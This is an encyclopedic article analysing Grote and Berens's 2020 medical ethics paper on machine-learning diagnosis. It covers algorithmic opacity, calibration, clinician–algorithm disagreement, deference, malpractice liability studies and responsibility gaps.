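# Grote and Berens's "On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare" (2020)

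## What the paper is and how widely it has been used

*On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (2020) is a medical ethics paper by the philosopher Thomas Grote and the neuroscientist and machine-learning researcher Philipp Berens, both at the University of Tübingen. It discusses software that learns from past cases to diagnose disease or recommend treatment, and how working with it affects clinicians' judgement. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published the paper online in November 2019 and in print in March 2020 (volume 46, issue 3, pages 205–211). Grote was the main author. Berens wrote the second section, a primer on machine learning, and commented on the rest.

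Grote and Berens argue that a common case for algorithms in the medical literature of the time relied on "shaky assumptions", and that even someone who accepts its premises should expect drawbacks along with the benefits. According to that case, clinicians are prone to bias and error, hospitals are slow and wasteful, and algorithms will help with both. Grote and Berens acknowledge the evidence for it. They cite a US National Academy of Sciences estimate that diagnostic error affects around 5% of American adults who seek care and contributes to about 10% of patient deaths. They also cite work by Walsh and colleagues, whose algorithms predicted imminent suicide attempts from health records with high accuracy, a task at which clinicians had done little better than chance for decades. The drawback they identify is opacity, which means that users cannot find out or understand why an algorithm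 gave a particular output. A clinician may therefore have a more accurate source of diagnoses but be unable to properly judge its reliability in the case in front of her.

Grote and Berens argue that a clinician has to decide how much weight to give an algorithm's output when it conflicts with her own diagnosis, and then has to answer for the decision. They expect this to push some clinicians towards defensive medicine, choosing what protects them from blame over what is best for the patient. They also expect patients to have too little information to give proper consent. In hospitals as a whole, they worry that it will be unclear who is responsible for harm, that errors will affect some groups more than others, and that a hospital's standards will shift towards those built into its algorithm. They conclude that none of these points is a "knockout argument" against machine learning in medicine,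 which they say might well lead to better outcomes.

### How the software learns

Older diagnostic programs mostly followed rules. An expert system stores if-then rules written by specialists, such as which diseases to consider given certain symptoms and which test to order to tell them apart. Anyone can trace a proposed diagnosis back to the rules that produced it. A machine learning system instead learns patterns from labelled examples. For instance, a developer collects many thousands of photographs of the retina, each graded by eye specialists for some disease, and a training procedure finds which features of the images go with which grades.

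The systems Grote and Berens have in mind are mostly deep neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units called nodes. The bottom layer takes in the image as numbers, one or more for each pixel. A typical node multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the first diagnoses are worthless. Training consists of running a labelled image through the network, measuring how far the output is from the label, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a very large number of these corrections, the lower layers detect features such as edges and patches of colour, and the higher layers detect more abstract patterns. The top layer gives a score between 0 and 1 for each possible diagnosis.

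The network has to perform well on images it did not see in training. With so many adjustable weights, it can fit its training images almost perfectly and still fail on new ones, so developers need very large data sets or techniques, known as regularisation, that limit how complicated the learned function can become. Two features of this process matter for the rest of the paper. The labels usually come from clinicians, so the network learns to reproduce expert verdicts, and nobody writes down the rule it ends up applying.

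The paper separates rules from learning less neatly than this suggests. In the primer, Berens classes IBM's Watson Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, as an advanced expert system. Watson is later the main example of what can go wrong when hospitals rely on machine learning. Grote and Berens fairly note in a footnote that an expert system can contain a machine-learning component, but Watson, the most prominent failure they discuss, is still an awkward example of machine learning.

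### The "expert-level" studies

The immediate prompt for the paper was a series of studies that compared neural networks with specialists and reported that the networks did as well or better. Esteva and colleagues had done this for photographs of skin lesions, some of them cancerous. De Fauw and colleagues had built a system that assessed retinal scans for some 50 diseases and suggested which patients needed urgent attention. These results explain why two researchers in Tübingen considered the ethics of medical AI a pressing question in 2019. However, they date from the second half of the 2010s and come from image classifiers built for a single kind of picture, so they don't show what medical AI can do today.

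Grote and Berens objected to how such comparisons were made. In the skin-cancer study, dermatologists had to judge from clinical images in a fairly short time. A clinician making a real diagnosis usually has longer. She takes a history, examines the patient, orders tests, perhaps asks a colleague, and revises her working hypothesis as the results come in.

Grote took this criticism further in a later essay for a general audience, *Where Algorithms and People Are Allies* (2021). He wrote that the studies suited the algorithms' strengths because the specialists had no patient records, no instruments and no patient to talk to. He thought it a bigger problem that a contest between doctor and algorithm shows very little about how a doctor performs *with* an algorithm, which is the arrangement most researchers recommend. Grote and Berens had already noted in 2020 that few rigorous prospective studies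 had shown better outcomes for patients.

This complaint is in tension with the paper's conclusion, where Grote and Berens write of "plenty of evidence of machine learning algorithms outsmarting their human counterparts". Studies of that design support only the narrower claim that the networks matched or beat specialists on certain images, with no other information available. The overstatement does little damage to the main argument, which is that the clinician's difficulties would remain even if the algorithms were more accurate.

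### Confidence scores and the three kinds of opacity

A network's score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its actual accuracy. In a well-calibrated network, 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence should be right.

Suppose a network diagnoses 200 skin lesions. It gets 95 right out of the 100 it diagnoses with a confidence of 0.95, and 65 right out of the 100 it diagnoses with a confidence of 0.65. This network is perfectly calibrated, and a dermatologist can use its confidence scores to see which half of the cases deserve a second look. A second network also gets 160 of the 200 right, but its confidence is 0.95 every time. Both networks are 80% accurate, but the second is overconfident. Its scores imply 190 correct diagnoses, and a dermatologist can't use them to judge where the 40 errors are likely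 to be. The expert-level studies supplied headline accuracy figures, which would be the same for both networks.

Grote and Berens report that deep neural networks tended to be overconfident. Clinicians are no safer a benchmark, because a person's feeling of being 80% sure can differ considerably from any mathematical notion of confidence. If the clinician and the algorithm were both accurate and well calibrated, Grote and Berens say, it would be clear how the clinician should decide. At the time, a clinician whose diagnosis of a skin disease conflicted with the algorithm's could not resolve the disagreement by comparing their confidence levels.

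Calibration is the easier of the two obstacles to fix. Developers can run a system on cases with confirmed diagnoses, compare its scores with the results and rescale them, without knowing how the network works inside. The correction holds only as long as later patients resemble those in the test set. That is a serious limit in medicine, but it is a common one and can be measured.

Opacity goes deeper. For this part of the argument Grote and Berens borrow a framework from the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who separates three sources of it:

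- corporate secrecy, where a company keeps the workings of its algorithm to itself;
- technical illiteracy, where users lack the training to make sense of the algorithm;
- mathematical complexity, where the algorithm represents what it has learned in a form that humans cannot follow.

Grote and Berens regard only mathematical complexity as an intrinsic problem of machine learning, because it comes from the architecture of the systems. Regulators could in principle deal with secrecy by setting standards for disclosure, and medical schools could deal with illiteracy by teaching, but neither would remove the complexity. A dermatologist with a second degree in computer science and the complete list of a network's weights could, with enough patience, recompute the score for a given lesion. She still could not say what about the lesion produced the score, because the learned rule is spread across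 an enormous number of weights, few or none of which correspond to anything she would recognise, such as an irregular border.

Grote and Berens slightly overstate their point when they call opacity "intrinsic to machine learning". They contrast opaque algorithms with interpretable ones, and machine learning also includes short decision trees learned from patient data, which a clinician can read and follow. Their claim holds for deep neural networks, which produced the results on skin and eye disease.

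According to the paper, the best remedy at the time was a visualisation that marks the regions of an image that mattered most for the output. Such a heat map can show that a network responded to the lesion rather than to a ruler next to it, but not why that region pointed to one disease rather than another. Grote later asked how far such pictures might mislead doctors or encourage them to see what they already expect, and he knew of only a few studies that had systematically examined how explanations affect diagnosis. In the paper, Grote and Berens acknowledged that some of the problems they raised might need revising in light of the research then under way on explainable systems. They also asked who the explanation is for, since a data scientist, a clinician and a patient would each need a different one.

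### Citations and the WHO guidance

The paper quickly reached readers outside philosophy. In February 2020, an entry in the medical reading digest Links Medicus, also titled *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-making in Healthcare*, recommended it along with a commentary on the website Mad in America.

Raw citation counts are a poor measure of a paper's influence in this field. *Artificial intelligence in hospitals*, a review of the ethical literature, traced how 15 central articles from 2016 to 2020 cited one another and found that the pattern often differed from the citation totals in Google Scholar and Scopus. The most cited article in its network was an empirical study by Gulshan and colleagues on detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Ethicists used its findings and stated limitations as a starting point.

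A better sign of the paper's reach is that the World Health Organization's guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health cites it. WHO launched the guidance on 28 June 2021, according to Alzheimer Europe's *WHO launches global report on AI and health* (2021), and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, later issued its own edition. In ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), Grote and Berens's paper is entry 149 in the reference list, and the chapter on ethical challenges cites it repeatedly.

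Section 6.4 of the guidance, on responsibility, repeats Grote and Berens's figures on diagnostic error but states them more strongly. Grote and Berens wrote that errors are assumed to "contribute to" approximately 10% of patient deaths, while the guidance says that errors "account for" 10% of them. That is a considerably stronger claim, because an error that contributes to a death may be one of several causes. The drafters credit the numbers to the National Academy but cite Grote and Berens's paper for them, which may explain the change in wording. The same passage cites Grote and Berens for the hope that machine learning will reduce inefficiency and allocate resources better, provided that the data are accurate and representative. In the paper, that hope is part of the optimistic story that Grote and Berens set out to question.

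Section 6.4.1 follows the paper more closely. When a whole health system adopts an algorithm, the developer, the institution and the physician may all have contributed to a patient's injury, "yet none is fully to blame". WHO's drafters then go beyond the paper by suggesting that accountability may rest with the agency or institution that selected, validated and deployed the system.

The WHO guidance draws most heavily on the paper in section 6.5.1, which presents "peer disagreement" between a doctor and a machine as a likely result of using AI for more complex care. It sets out the dilemma much as Grote and Berens do. A doctor gets little value from the machine if she ignores it, but may undermine her authority and weaken her accountability if she accepts its answer. Here too the guidance is worded more firmly than the paper, which calls fusing the two judgements "almost impossible", while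 the guidance says there are "no means" of combining them. The guidance also adds a patient, absent from the paper's version, who has to choose between trusting the doctor and trusting the technology, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the competence of either. The paper is the only source cited in that paragraph, so the passage shows that WHO's drafters found the problem important but does not independently support the argument.

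The guidance lists explainability among its core principles, but its drafters resist the view that transparency should win whenever it conflicts with accuracy. They point out that doctors have long used treatments before anyone understood how they worked, and that it may matter more to explain how a system was validated, and whether the case at hand falls within the range where it performs reliably, than to explain how it reached a particular result. Grote and Berens also observe that doctors have used drugs before anyone understood how they worked, but they leave open whether greater reliability would be enough to justify using an opaque algorithm.

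## When a clinician and an algorithm disagree

Grote and Berens build their argument around one imagined case. A clinician examines a patient with a skin disease and diagnoses disease x with a confidence of 0.8. An algorithm screens the evidence and returns disease y with a similar confidence. Grote and Berens ask whether she should wake her superior for another opinion, or whether the superior would be right to be angry because the algorithm had already supplied a clear diagnosis.

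A clinician who disagrees with an algorithm has little basis for deciding which diagnosis is right. If another doctor disagreed with her, she could ask him why, but she can't ask an opaque algorithm. A confidence of 0.8 also may not mean the same thing for the algorithm as it does for her. Grote and Berens conclude that she can keep her own diagnosis or adopt the algorithm's, and that combining the two is "almost impossible".

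### What the two scores could tell her

A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much depends on calibration. Suppose that diseases x and y are the only possible diagnoses, that they are equally common, and that the clinician and the algorithm rely on independent evidence. If both are well calibrated, the clinician's verdict favours x by odds of 4 to 1 (0.8 to 0.2) and the algorithm's favours y by the same odds. The two verdicts cancel out, so each disease has a probability of 0.5.

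Suppose the algorithm is overconfident and right only 60% of the time when it reports 0.8. Its output then favours y by 1.5 to 1. The odds on x are 4 divided by 1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, which gives x a probability of about 0.73. If instead the clinician is overconfident by the same amount, the probability of x is about 0.27. She would see the same two scores in all three situations.

Good calibration would therefore give the clinician a clear decision rule, as Grote and Berens say, but in this case the rule would not settle the diagnosis. At even odds, she should order a biopsy or another test or, if the patient can't wait, consider which disease would be more dangerous to miss.

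The least realistic assumption here is that the clinician's and the algorithm's judgments are independent. Both are based on the same lesion, and the algorithm probably learned from labels by doctors with much the same training as hers. Multiplying the odds therefore counts some of the evidence twice, so 0.73 is only a rough guide.

Still, "almost impossible" is too strong. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022), Grote and Keeling suggest combining the two verdicts by adding the clinician's probabilities to the algorithm's and rescaling the result, which gives 0.5 for each disease in the skin case. They offer this only as one plausible method, and it carries over any overconfidence in the original scores. The clinician lacks a measurement of how far to trust each score, but a hospital could collect that.

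### The supposed stalemate

Philosophers call this kind of conflict peer disagreement, where two equally competent parties differ over the same claim. On the Equal Weight View, a peer's opinion should count as much as one's own, which Grote and Berens take to favour adopting the algorithm's answer in place of the clinician's. On the Steadfast View, one may reasonably keep one's own belief, which they take to favour the clinician keeping her diagnosis. They call the result a stalemate.

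The first of these steps looks like a mistake. For Adam Elga and David Christensen, two philosophers closely associated with the Equal Weight View, equal weight seems to mean moving halfway towards the other party's opinion. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, also read the view as requiring people to lower their confidence in their own opinion, not to switch to the other one. In the skin case, the clinician's confidence in x should fall from 0.8 to around 0.5, which gives her no more reason to adopt y than to keep x. To reach 0.8 confidence in y, she would have to give her own judgement no weight, and she would then not be treating the algorithm as a peer.

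The two views still conflict after this correction, but the clinician can use the Equal Weight View to decide whether to wake her superior. If she should now regard the diagnosis as open, she has a good reason to wake him.

Some evidence suggests that doctors already average their own judgement with an algorithm's. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave British general practitioners (GPs) written descriptions of imaginary patients with possible bowel cancer. The doctors estimated each patient's risk, saw the estimate of an established risk calculator, and could then revise their own. On average they gave the two estimates equal weight, which would move a doctor who started at 10% and saw 30% to 20%. In most earlier experiments, which often used students and low-stakes questions, people had stayed much closer to their first answer.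 The calculator did not have substantially less influence when it conflicted with the doctor's own estimate, although experienced GPs in an earlier interview study had said they ignored it in such cases.

An average can hide a split between doctors who ignore the calculator and doctors who copy it. Doctors can also adjust a risk estimate more easily than a diagnosis, because there is no disease halfway between x and y.

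### Why a colleague is easier to trust

Grote and Berens don't think that a clinician should rely only on her own mind, since doctors depend on colleagues and instruments all the time. To work out when such dependence is justified, they turn to the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who sets two conditions for accepting a claim on trust:

- The source must be so well placed that the claim almost certainly counts as knowledge, and better placed than the person relying on it.
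- The person relying on the source must recognise this, and must know of no evidence to the contrary.

A junior doctor can often tell that a renowned specialist is better placed than she is to make a diagnosis. Grote and Berens argue that she can't tell this about an algorithm, because it is opaque and overconfident. She can also discuss a disagreement with a specialist. Grote and Berens cite Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that people are bad at evaluating their own arguments but good at finding the flaws in other people's. Two doctors who talk through a disagreement are therefore likely to reach a better diagnosis than one doctor thinking alone. In 2020, Grote and Berens considered such an exchange with an algorithm unfeasible, but conceivable in the future.

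Fricker's conditions fit this case poorly. They require a superior source, so a peer fails them by definition. A clinician who has just diagnosed x already has evidence against y, so under the second condition as Grote and Berens state it, she could hardly defer to anyone who disagreed with her, including the renowned specialist. The real difference between the specialist and the algorithm is that the specialist can give reasons and respond to hers.

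Grote and Berens conclude from this that the algorithm challenges the clinician's epistemic authority, her standing as someone whose judgement others have good reason to accept. In *The Deception of Certainty*, Funer (2022) writes that many patients never ask a physician to justify her advice, but they trust her partly because she could and would do so. A doctor who defers to the algorithm and passes on an unexplained output loses that basis for trust, while one who keeps her own diagnosis can still explain it, even if she can't explain why the algorithm's answer was different.

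Some medical systems can now state reasons in plain language, which brings the exchange that Grote and Berens imagined closer. However, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, warns that written rationales, like heat maps, can make a system seem more interpretable than it is. A stated reason may still draw a clinician's attention to something she had missed, but it is weaker evidence of how the system reached its answer.

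### Does the paper recommend deference?

Grote and Berens are unclear about whether a clinician who disagrees with an algorithm should defer to it. They write that it "might be argued" that deferring is a reasonable choice, "especially for a novice", because the algorithm has probably learned from several experts, then add that no algorithm is foolproof. A few paragraphs later, they write that deferring "lacks proper epistemic support" but is still "compelling".

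Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, nevertheless count the paper as a "milder version" of what they call the deference approach. In their introduction they go further, citing the paper for the view that clinicians *should* defer. They quote the key sentence without its opening words, "It might be argued, however, that", and its closing words, "especially for a novice". These omissions make a possible argument that applies mainly to inexperienced doctors read like general advice.

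The label fits the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch far better. In a passage that Pozzi and colleagues quote, they write that a practitioner who meets her epistemic obligation "will align her medical verdict with that of the superior AI system". They regret the consequences for patient-centred medicine but still think she ought to accept the system's verdict. Grote and Berens don't assume that the AI system is superior.

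Pozzi and colleagues have some support in the text, since Grote and Berens say that the Equal Weight View makes deferring to the algorithm "the most reasonable choice". But Grote and Berens regard that as one side of a stalemate. The paper makes most sense as an account of why clinicians will feel drawn to defer, partly to protect themselves from blame, even though they often lack the grounds to do so.

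Grote and Berens's later work supports this reading. In *How competitors become collaborators* (2022), they treat overreliance on algorithms as a problem and discuss four factors that may lead to it: false expectations, miscalibrated uncertainties, outputs without explanations, and the social and technical setting in which doctors use the software. They also argue that clinicians will have to adjust if the collaboration is to work. In his 2021 essay, Grote cited a series of studies in which novices in particular tended to adopt an algorithm's diagnosis over their own, and so risked being misled by a wrong one. This weakens the exception for novices, because although they have the most to gain from a good algorithm, they are also the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

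### Trusting a track record

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor can be justified in trusting an algorithm without seeing inside it. They doubt that explanation tools can solve the problem of opacity, because such a tool is usually another algorithm, and the doctor has to trust that its heat map or decision tree represents the first one correctly. They propose "computational reliabilism", the view that a doctor may believe a result because the process behind it produces trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for this comes from tests against known solutions and experimental data, checks that results do not depend on quirks of the model, the system's record in use, and expert judgement. A doctor could then trust the chemotherapy dose that a well-tested system recommends without knowing how the system calculated it.

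If this is right, a clinician can assess an algorithm's standing, and Grote and Berens were too quick to rule it out. But Durán and Jongsma don't think that a justified belief settles what to do. Their example is a system that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Doctors who trust the prediction completely can still disagree about which response is safer. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

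Critics replied in the same journal that the line between what a doctor may believe and what she may do is not always so clear in medicine. For instance, software that labels a mole "suspicious" has a built-in threshold, and whoever set it decided how many false alarms to accept for each extra cancer caught.

An algorithm's track record is also a weaker guide to who is right in a disagreement than it seems. Suppose that only two diseases are possible, that the clinician is right about 800 of 1,000 patients and the algorithm about 900, and that their errors are independent. They will both be right about 720 patients and both wrong about 20. They will disagree about the other 260, and the algorithm will be right about 180 of those. Its accuracy is therefore 90% overall but only 69% when the clinician disagrees with it. She still has a reason to lean towards its answer, but a much weaker one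 than 90% accuracy would give her.

Those 260 patients are also the only ones for whom the algorithm can change the diagnosis. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) build on this point in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*. An algorithm can outperform physicians only by sometimes contradicting them. Accurate recommendations are not enough, because physicians do not know how to make good use of information that conflicts with what they already believe.

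In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange offers a more practical test. He argues that a reliable system's output should be one reason among others and not replace the user's own reasons. The user should normally defer to a system with an established advantage, unless the case lies outside the area in which developers validated the system, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has reasons that the system probably did not take into account. The clinician in the skin case can check the last of these without understanding the network. She may know, for example, that the patient started a new drug last week, which a photograph of the rash would not show.

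### Calling in a second doctor

Kempt and Nagel answer the question about the superior with a rule. The physician in charge can go ahead if a diagnostic system's output agrees with her diagnosis, but she must get a second opinion from another physician if the output contradicts it.

Kempt and Nagel's argument starts from the purpose of a second opinion, which is to let two doctors who disagree exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they see that they need more evidence. An algorithm cannot respond to a physician's reasons. If she adjusts its settings until the answer looks sensible, she has only confirmed what she already thought. Kempt and Nagel compare her to a doctor whose trusted colleague gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before he can explain it. They argue that the doctor should not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, however good his record was.

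Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that the rule has drawbacks. It saves less time than full automation would, and they don't apply it in places that have no doctors. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a blog post about their paper, they add that a physician might look at the algorithm's answer first and fit her own diagnosis to it. The two would then never disagree, so the rule would never apply.

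Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement between a doctor and an algorithm needs justifying too. The two may reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, and if the algorithm is opaque, the doctor can't find out whether they have. Jongsma and Sand argue that if disagreement calls for a second physician, so does agreement. Every case would then need a second physician, and the software would make diagnosis slower.

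As a claim about probability, this is too strong. In the example with 1,000 patients, the clinician is wrong in 180 of the 260 disagreements but in only 20 of the 740 agreements, so it makes sense to have the second doctor review the disagreements. But these figures assume that the clinician and the algorithm err independently, and an algorithm trained on doctors' labels may well repeat doctors' mistakes. In the worst case, the clinician would make all 100 of the algorithm's errors. They would then agree about 900 patients and be wrong about 100 of them, and the rule would catch none of those shared errors. A hospital that adopted the rule would be wise to have a second doctor check a sample of the agreements too.

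In a doctoral thesis on how clinicians work with AI, Rosenbacke (2025) calls this kind of mistake a false confirmation, which occurs when the clinician is wrong and the system's output agrees with her. Pozzi and colleagues take up the idea and warn that such cases can make a doctor more certain of a wrong decision and less inclined to question it.

### Letting the disagreement stand

Pozzi and colleagues also question whether doctors should always try to resolve a disagreement. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician, Dr Parker, prefers to give no drugs and monitor the patient closely. Both options are cautious, but the full dose guards against the clot and Dr Parker's plan guards against bleeding. Dr Parker has also seen that the patient is stable and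 knows the patient fears the drugs. She might decide on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the system had first proposed.

A disagreement between a clinician and an algorithm may stem from different evidence, different weighing of the same evidence, or different priorities among values. Each calls for a different response, so Grote and Berens think it would be a mistake to ask only who has the greater authority. Consulting a second physician might take valuable time and add a third opinion. They conclude that no standard procedure could cover every kind of disagreement.

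This is convincing for treatment, where there are often several reasonable options and the patient's wishes matter. It helps less with the skin case, where at least one of the two diagnoses is wrong. Pozzi and colleagues would have the clinician in that case reconsider, gather more evidence or repeat the tests, which is close to what the Equal Weight View recommends. A doctor on a night shift also needs a default for when she has no time to work out what kind of disagreement she is having, which Kempt and Nagel's rule at least provides.

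### Is the algorithm still a peer?

All of this assumes the clinician and the algorithm are about equally good. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right in 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

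With gaps that large, a generalist and this system are not peers, at least on cases like these. If their errors on the emergency cases were independent, then when exactly one of them was right, it would be the system about four and a half times as often as the doctor. Giving their judgments equal weight would therefore give the system's too little. The case for deference is much stronger than it was in 2020, but it now rests on the system's greater accuracy rather than on the Equal Weight View.

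The study also addresses one of Grote and Berens's complaints about earlier comparisons, that doctors had to judge from images alone, by letting both sides gather information step by step. But the doctors were generalists. Park (2026), in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), relays a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that in a real hospital specialists or teams would handle cases this difficult. The study did not test the situation in the skin case, where the doctor has examined the patient in person and may be a specialist. The simulation also did not establish whether patients would do better, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients. For the clinician in Grote and Berens's example, the most useful result would be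 how often the system is right when it disagrees with the doctor who has examined the patient.

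## Blame, responsibility and clinical skill

Grote and Berens argue that a clinician who disagrees with an algorithm has a motive to follow it whatever her evidence supports. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A clinician must be able to justify her decisions, and others may blame her for a serious diagnostic error.
2. She knows that the algorithm disagrees with her.
3. She can't get its reasons. At best she knows its general accuracy or has a heat map.
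4. If she follows a generally accurate algorithm, she has a justification to offer.
5. If she overrides it and turns out to be wrong, she looks as if she irresponsibly ignored evidence.

Grote and Berens call the result defensive medicine, and they expect time pressure to make it worse. But deferring to the algorithm for self-protection harms patients only when the evidence favors overriding it. If the algorithm is usually right when it disagrees with the clinician, a clinician who defers to protect herself also picks the likelier diagnosis. Deferring does harm when she has important information that the algorithm lacks and keeps quiet about it.

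Grote and Berens add that the clinician may start to interpret the rest of the evidence as confirming the algorithm's diagnosis, so working with algorithms may foster "dogmatism or gullibility". They don't distinguish the two, but presumably a gullible clinician accepts the output without good grounds, and a dogmatic one sticks to it after the test results begin to count against it. They present this as a risk and give no evidence that clinicians change in this way.

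### How mock jurors judge the doctor

Whether following an algorithm protects a doctor depends on how other people react. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this on about 2,000 American adults. In their story, a hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor accepts or rejects the advice. The patient is harmed in every version. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

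Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely on court-appointed medical experts, not lay juries. The average ratings, where higher means more reasonable, were:

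| Dose given and AI's advice | US adults (Tobia and colleagues) | US adults (Tacconelli and colleagues) | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI agreed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, AI disagreed | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High dose, AI agreed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, AI disagreed | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The journal prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

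In the first experiment, participants rated the same treatment 1.22 points lower if the AI had advised against it, whichever dose the doctor gave. They took off only 0.68 points for the unusual dose. This is good support for Grote and Berens. In the repeat, which Tacconelli and colleagues present as a replication, Americans took off 0.42 points when the doctor went against the AI. The pattern recurred, but the penalty was only about a third as large. The two teams recruited through different survey companies, so the smaller penalty doesn't necessarily mean that Americans had become less impressed by AI.

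Once a doctor has seen the AI's advice, she is clearly safer accepting it if it recommends standard care. If it recommends something unusual, none of the three groups in the later experiment judged accepting it significantly differently from rejecting it. Deferring to the AI therefore protects her least where it has most to add to ordinary practice. All but one of the sixteen average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, so participants were fairly tolerant even of doctors who overrode the AI and harmed the patient.

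Radiologists seem to have more to fear. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge radiologists facing lawsuits over missed abnormalities. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), participants sided with the patient over a missed brain bleed just over 56% of the time when the story did not mention AI. The figure fell only to 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too, but rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When both had missed the bleed and participants were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient.

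The order of work also matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint, reports a follow-up with 282 participants in which the AI flagged a scan and the radiologist wrongly found no bleed. When participants read that she had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient. When they read that she had also looked at it beforehand without the AI, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. Reading first without the AI also stops her from fitting her diagnosis to its answer, a danger that Kempt and Nagel saw in their second-opinion rule. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the preprint, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety and leads to extra scans and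 tests. Grote and Berens feared something close to this.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge and elsewhere, however, found that people were more likely to blame a hospital, complain and consider suing when an adverse event involved AI than when it involved only a human physician. The reaction was weaker if physicians had actively worked with the AI instead of simply relying on it. A hospital may therefore be better protected if its physicians visibly use their own judgement than if they defer to the AI.

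Clinicians give mixed accounts of overriding AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 surveyed radiologists worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, some radiologists in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) were wary at first of disagreeing with software that reads chest X-rays. They soon became comfortable overriding it because they had the patient's history and earlier images, which the software lacked.

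At least one hospital has written the incentive to agree with AI into its rules. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes a ward in Shenzhen where a clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation is liable for any resulting harm. If she and the AI are both wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review the case together. She is also liable if she skips the mandatory checks, so she can't safely agree without checking, but a clinician who doubts the AI's recommendation still has a clear reason to accept it.

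### Negligence when the algorithm is better on average

*Explainability matters* (2025), a paper on liability rules in healthcare, argues that following the algorithm looks legally safer for a doctor. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, is more cautious, arguing that under English law an algorithm's better average record does not oblige a doctor to follow it. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, and whether that opinion withstands logical scrutiny. Berz adds that the algorithm may outperform the average doctor but not the one being sued, and that the claimant would have to show that its superiority was decisive for this patient.

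Berz holds that a doctor can have a duty to follow a tool's output only under several conditions. The tool must have regulatory approval and suit the case. Its use must have become ordinary practice, or a body such as NICE, which issues guidance for the NHS, must have endorsed it. The doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool produced its recommendation. Even then, she may depart from the recommendation if she can explain why.

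The algorithm in the skin-disease case gives no reasons, so it would fail the last of these tests and the clinician would have no duty to follow it. She also couldn't use it as a defence, because following an output that conflicts with her other findings may be negligent. If Berz is right, the law gives her less reason to practise defensive medicine than Grote and Berens suppose. But Berz is proposing how courts should extend existing doctrine to AI, and a clinician on a night shift is more likely to act on fear of liability than on the details of case law.

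### Watson and the responsibility gap

Grote and Berens turn from the clinician to the institution, using IBM's Watson as an example. Many of its cancer treatment recommendations were wrong, which put patients at risk. Grote and Berens attribute these errors to training that relied mostly on a small number of invented cases instead of a large set of real ones.

Suppose a patient receives the wrong treatment on Watson's advice. The developer trained the system badly, the hospital may have pressed the clinician to base her decisions on it, and the clinician made the final decision. Grote and Berens conclude that each has contributed and none is fully to blame. They see the same difficulty with self-driving cars, and borrow from that debate the suggestion that closing such responsibility gaps may require less individualistic ideas, such as distributed or collective responsibility. They admit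 it is unclear how the law could adopt these ideas.

Watson is a weak example of a responsibility gap. A company that trains a cancer tool on invented patients has made an identifiable mistake, and a hospital that pushes its staff to follow the tool's recommendations has made another. None of them is fully to blame, but that may only mean that several people are partly to blame, as when a surgeon and an anaesthetist both make errors in one operation.

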